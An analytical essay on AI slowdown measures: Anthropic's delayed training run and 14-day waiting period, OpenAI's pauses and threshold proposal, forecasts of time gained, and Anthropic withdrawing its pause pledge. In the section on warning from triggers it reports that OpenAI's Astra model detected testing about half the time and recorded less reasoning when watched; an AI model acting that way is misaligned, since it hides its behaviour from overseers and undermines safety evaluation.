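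Amodei announced the delay and a waiting period on 30 November. Whenever Anthropic finishes training a model more advanced than existing ones, its staff will have to wait 14 days before using it in capability research. He called this an experiment. He also wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days at first and lets an agency extend the wait substantially.

In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". Its account doesn't include the length of the pause, so readers can't work out from it how much time the pause gained. OpenAI also paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking, according to *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026).

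The length of a delay is a poor guide to how much later AI will arrive. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Eli Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project used his group's forecasting model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week delay gains only two to three days. He thought this was a slight underestimate. Anthropic has postponed one training run but has not stopped its research, so by January its staff may have better methods to use in the run.

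Lifland was more positive about waiting periods. He estimated that if Anthropic kept up its 14-day wait while AI was taking over AI research, full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The figures for the longer wait assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he considers generous. All these estimates are medians with high uncertainty.

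Waiting periods gain less than their length because researchers can carry on with the previous model. A simple version of the calculation is:

delay per model = length of wait × (1 − old research speed ÷ new research speed)

If each model makes research a quarter faster than the one before, a 14-day wait delays the next model by 14 × (1 − 1 ÷ 1.25), or 2.8 days. Over six generations, that adds up to about 17 days, close to Lifland's two weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) counted the full 14 days for each of six generations and got 84 days. He chose assumptions that favoured Anthropic, including no progress during the waits, and still found the offer hopelessly inadequate.

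A safety measure that still needs 24 months of work at the end of 2026 would be finished nine months after OpenAI's March 2028 target, and one that needs 48 months would be finished 33 months after it. The table shows how much of those shortfalls would remain if OpenAI adopted each kind of slowdown, using Lifland's estimates for the first three. The last two rows show the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September he hoped to gain.

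| Slowdown | Months gained | 24 months of work | 48 months of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | 0.1 | 8.9 late | 32.9 late |
| 14-day wait | 0.5 | 8.5 late | 32.5 late |
| 60- to 90-day wait | 2 | 7 late | 31 late |
| One extra year | 12 | 3 early | 21 late |
| Two extra years | 24 | 15 early | 9 late |

The waiting period that Amodei wants in law would therefore gain only about a sixth of one extra year, unless the agency lengthened it. His proposed law would also let the government block models that reach certain thresholds without better safeguards, which could gain much more time.

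A delay can also free people to do safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei as saying that the pretraining delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed over 18,000 security issues. That count is weak evidence of how serious the issues were. Still, Anthropic's security upgrade was due three months after the company's earliest date for the target event, and extra staff may do more to close that gap than the two or three days.

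The 14-day wait has a similar benefit. Safety research is exempt from it, so Anthropic's safety researchers can use each new model two weeks before its capability researchers can.

### Delays that outsiders can't check

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original November date and the delay. Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to start training. It also decides what counts as safety research, which is exempt from the 14-day wait. *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that Amodei's essay doesn't say anyone will check the wait or record which jobs used the new model. Amodei wrote in the same essay that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution".

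The author nevertheless believes that Anthropic moved the run. The company had already told investors in its October registration statement about a delay of "more than a month" to protect the weights, and a false statement there carries legal risk. But if Anthropic had decided on the delay by October, the early 2027 date in that month's version of its Roadmap may already allow for it, in which case the delay adds nothing to the slack.

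Outsiders can more easily see when a company holds back a release. Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. Holding back a release protects the public from misuse, but it doesn't reduce the risks inside the company if staff keep using the model. Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model, which addresses those risks more directly.

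The embedded evaluators could check the 14-day waiting period, but thezvi writes that the companies are not giving evaluators the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A dated log of the jobs that used each new model might be enough for this check, because METR could use it to confirm the wait without learning how the model works.

### The pledge that Anthropic withdrew

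Anthropic used to promise more than this. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic removed this commitment on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it stopped while others carried on, less careful companies could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Rodriguez explains that OpenAI had made a similar allowance in 2025, saying it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones.

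The pledge was weaker than it looked because, from the second version of the policy, a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Williams and Freund had already thought the company was unlikely to pause. They came to prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep, but they still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks.

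Anthropic's reason for dropping the pledge also limits how far it can rely on slowing down. A company that refuses to fall behind can slow down only by as much as its lead. Amodei says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. On those figures, one company could gain a few months alone, and all the American companies together could gain six to twelve. His extra year would use up the largest lead he describes, and a second year would require China to slow down as well.

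Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That would be a reply to the charge of being overdue if he said what evidence would convince him, but thezvi found no explanation in the essay of how Anthropic would know it had reached that point.

### "If a model can do X, Y must be in place"

Anthropic's old policy tied its requirements to model capabilities rather than dates. For example, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level.

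A plan triggered by capabilities is a good answer to people who think detailed safety plans are premature, because it doesn't require a developer to know when AGI will arrive. If progress stalls, the developer spends little on safeguards it may never need, and if progress speeds up, the safeguards are required sooner. Those who object to detailed plans argue that nobody knows the date or how AGI will work, so any schedule written today will be wrong and much of the work will be wasted. Anthropic partly agrees. Its old policy specified safeguards for two levels beyond current models, but the new one covers only the next level because the company now regards planning further ahead as "overly rigid".

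Google DeepMind's 2025 safety paper deals with uncertain timelines in a related way. It aims for an "anytime" approach, in which a developer should be able to put the safety measures in place quickly if needed. The paper therefore concentrates on techniques that fit easily into the way companies already train models. It also assumes that capabilities will not jump far without a matching increase in computing power or research effort, which would give developers some warning.

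OpenAI's proposal of 30 November 2026, for shared safety checks at successive capability thresholds, applies the idea to the whole industry. OpenAI suggests defining the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text:

perplexity = e^(average of −ln *p*)

Here *p* is the probability the model assigned to each word, or piece of a word, that actually came next. A model that always assigns the right word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a better model has a lower perplexity.

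One advantage of perplexity is that it changes fairly smoothly. OpenAI has published its own progress on it over time, despite the commercial sensitivity. If OpenAI also named a threshold, outsiders could extend the curve and estimate the date when it would get there. But the proposal contains no figures. Perplexity can also fail to reflect dangerous changes, since training on hacking tasks can make a model much better at hacking without improving its prediction of ordinary text, so OpenAI wants to use it alongside other tests.

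### How much warning a trigger gives

The homeowner with the dead boiler could wait to order a new one until the first night the temperature falls to 5 °C. He would then not need to forecast when the first hard frost would come. But the new boiler has a lead time of 70 days, so if the frost came three weeks after that night, the boiler would arrive seven weeks too late.

A capability trigger has the same weakness. It works by itself only if the remaining lead time is no longer than the warning, the time between the trigger and the target event. Otherwise the developer has to hold back its models until the measure is ready:

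length of hold = remaining lead time − warning

With six months of warning, a measure that needs another 24 months requires a hold of 18 months, and one that needs 48 months requires a hold of 42. OpenAI's proposal seems to allow for holds this long, because it would bar developers from going beyond a threshold until they had shown that their safeguards were sufficient. If companies obeyed such a rule, no safeguard would come too late. But the longest delays that Anthropic and OpenAI have described lasted weeks or a few months, and Anthropic gave up its promise to hold because it feared falling behind.

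Faster progress also shortens the warning that a capability trigger gives. If AI is advancing twice as fast as it used to, as METR estimates for Anthropic, a trigger that once gave a year's notice now gives six months. Planning only one level ahead becomes riskier too. Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards took 20 months from written requirement to activation. A company that starts on the next level's safeguards only after reaching the current level will be late if its models reach the next level in less time than that.

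Developers could get more warning by using weaker capabilities as triggers. Anthropic's old policy had two thresholds for AI research, one for automating an entry-level researcher and a later one for dramatic acceleration, which Anthropic defined as compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year. Its new policy drops the earlier threshold and keeps the later one.

Somebody also has to notice that a model has reached the threshold and be willing to say so. Anthropic admitted that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare a threshold reached, because doing so could bring costly safeguards or a pause. Tests may not settle whether a model has reached one. Rodriguez says that about half the time, Astra detected that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they couldn't determine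 whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Lifland thinks the government should have the power to block models, but he expects endless disputes over individual decisions. He would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research.

Triggers therefore suit measures that a developer can switch on quickly, such as a stricter classifier, fewer permissions for an agent or a ban on internet access during training. Measures that take years need a start date, even when the forecast is uncertain. Many of them depend little on the details of future AI. A guarded data centre can protect any model's weights, and governments will need trained auditors however the models are designed.

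Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, apply this reasoning to the US government. They recommend "low-regret" steps that would let the government slow AI down later if it had to, and that have little downside if the danger turns out to be overblown. They do so without claiming to know that automated AI research is near or how dangerous it will be. A developer that considers detailed plans premature could do the same by starting the few long jobs and leaving the rest until capabilities trigger them.

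### Models too weak to study

Alignment research is harder to start early, because it depends on having capable enough models to study. Calls for a pause go back to 2023, but Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense then. The models could not act coherently in the world and could hardly deceive or manipulate anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are, in his view, an "almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well, so extra time is worth much more now.

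If he is right, some safety work had a latest start date that nobody could have met. For example, an alignment project that takes three years and must be finished by OpenAI's target of 31 March 2028 had to begin by the end of March 2025. If the first models worth studying appeared at the start of 2026, the project would have started at least nine months late.

A plan like this can't be finished in time unless the event is delayed. Earlier effort by the developer would not have helped, so the problem isn't neglect, but the developer still can't claim to be on schedule. It has to shorten the work, delay the event by nine months, or accept missing the deadline. An extra year in 2023 wouldn't have helped either, because the models and the event would both have come a year later, still 27 months apart.

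Amodei's argument applies to only part of the safety plan. Engineers didn't need a capable model to design secure hardware or plan a guarded building, and legislators didn't need one to write rules for audits. An extra year in 2023 would have given both groups more time. Amodei himself says that pacing gives society more time for public deliberation, and that benefit didn't depend on better models either.

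His argument is also about slowing down, not starting work. A company could have started on security in 2023 while developing its models at full speed. Not everyone agreed that alignment work had to wait. OpenAI set up its four-year superintelligence alignment project that July, but the project ended too soon to show whether the models of the time were good enough to learn from.

Critics should therefore ask, for each unstarted part of a plan, when somebody could first have done useful work on it. If that was before the latest start date, the developer could have started on time.

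### One year or many

Amodei believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. In his November essay, he still called a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first and AI will bring great benefits. He wants developers to keep going, but slowly enough to do it safely.

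Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. He doesn't believe researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence, even if companies use AI in the research as they plan to. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he concludes that the slowdown probably has to be international.

Amodei and Lifland may partly be answering different questions, since greatly reducing a risk takes less than making it very small. But Amodei also writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", and he seems to expect this from a much shorter slowdown, so they do disagree about how hard alignment is. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible and now heads the Alignment Research Center, lends some support to Lifland's view. He thinks no single current approach has better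 than even odds of letting people control superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*).

Lifland wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, which would gain time and show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then try to negotiate a deal like the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which pauses frontier development for "a couple of years", according to Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance*. If China refused and seemed set on racing, he would want American companies to resume work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

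A pause would have downsides. Fist and Khan warn that slowing AI could delay cures for diseases and other benefits. Semafor's writer replies that even if frontier development stopped today, existing models could drive years of innovation and growth.

In lectures in November 2026, Christiano said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and that developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down more sharply later. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. In his interview with Patel, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down.

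Delaying a model depends on security, because a company can't usefully hold back a model that someone else has stolen. Christiano expects that if a developer built very powerful AI and delayed using it for safety reasons, there would be a good chance of the model or the methods behind it leaking. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi adds that the developer would then be in a close race with someone even less able to build AI safely, and stopping would no longer be a realistic option. Christiano therefore wants the laboratories to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their weights and research secrets.

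Someone who accepts Amodei's reasoning about 2023 could object that now is still too early, and that a company that can spare only a few months should save them for when its models are more informative and better at safety research. That would make sense if the company could be sure it would be able to stop later. Christiano doubts this, because the secrets might leak and the company might not notice in time that things were going wrong.

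If Christiano is right, a developer that intends to rely on a later pause has to treat the ability to pause as a safety measure with its own lead time. The rough central estimate for reaching security at RAND's fourth level is 28 months, so to protect a pause in March 2028, the security work would have to start by November 2025.
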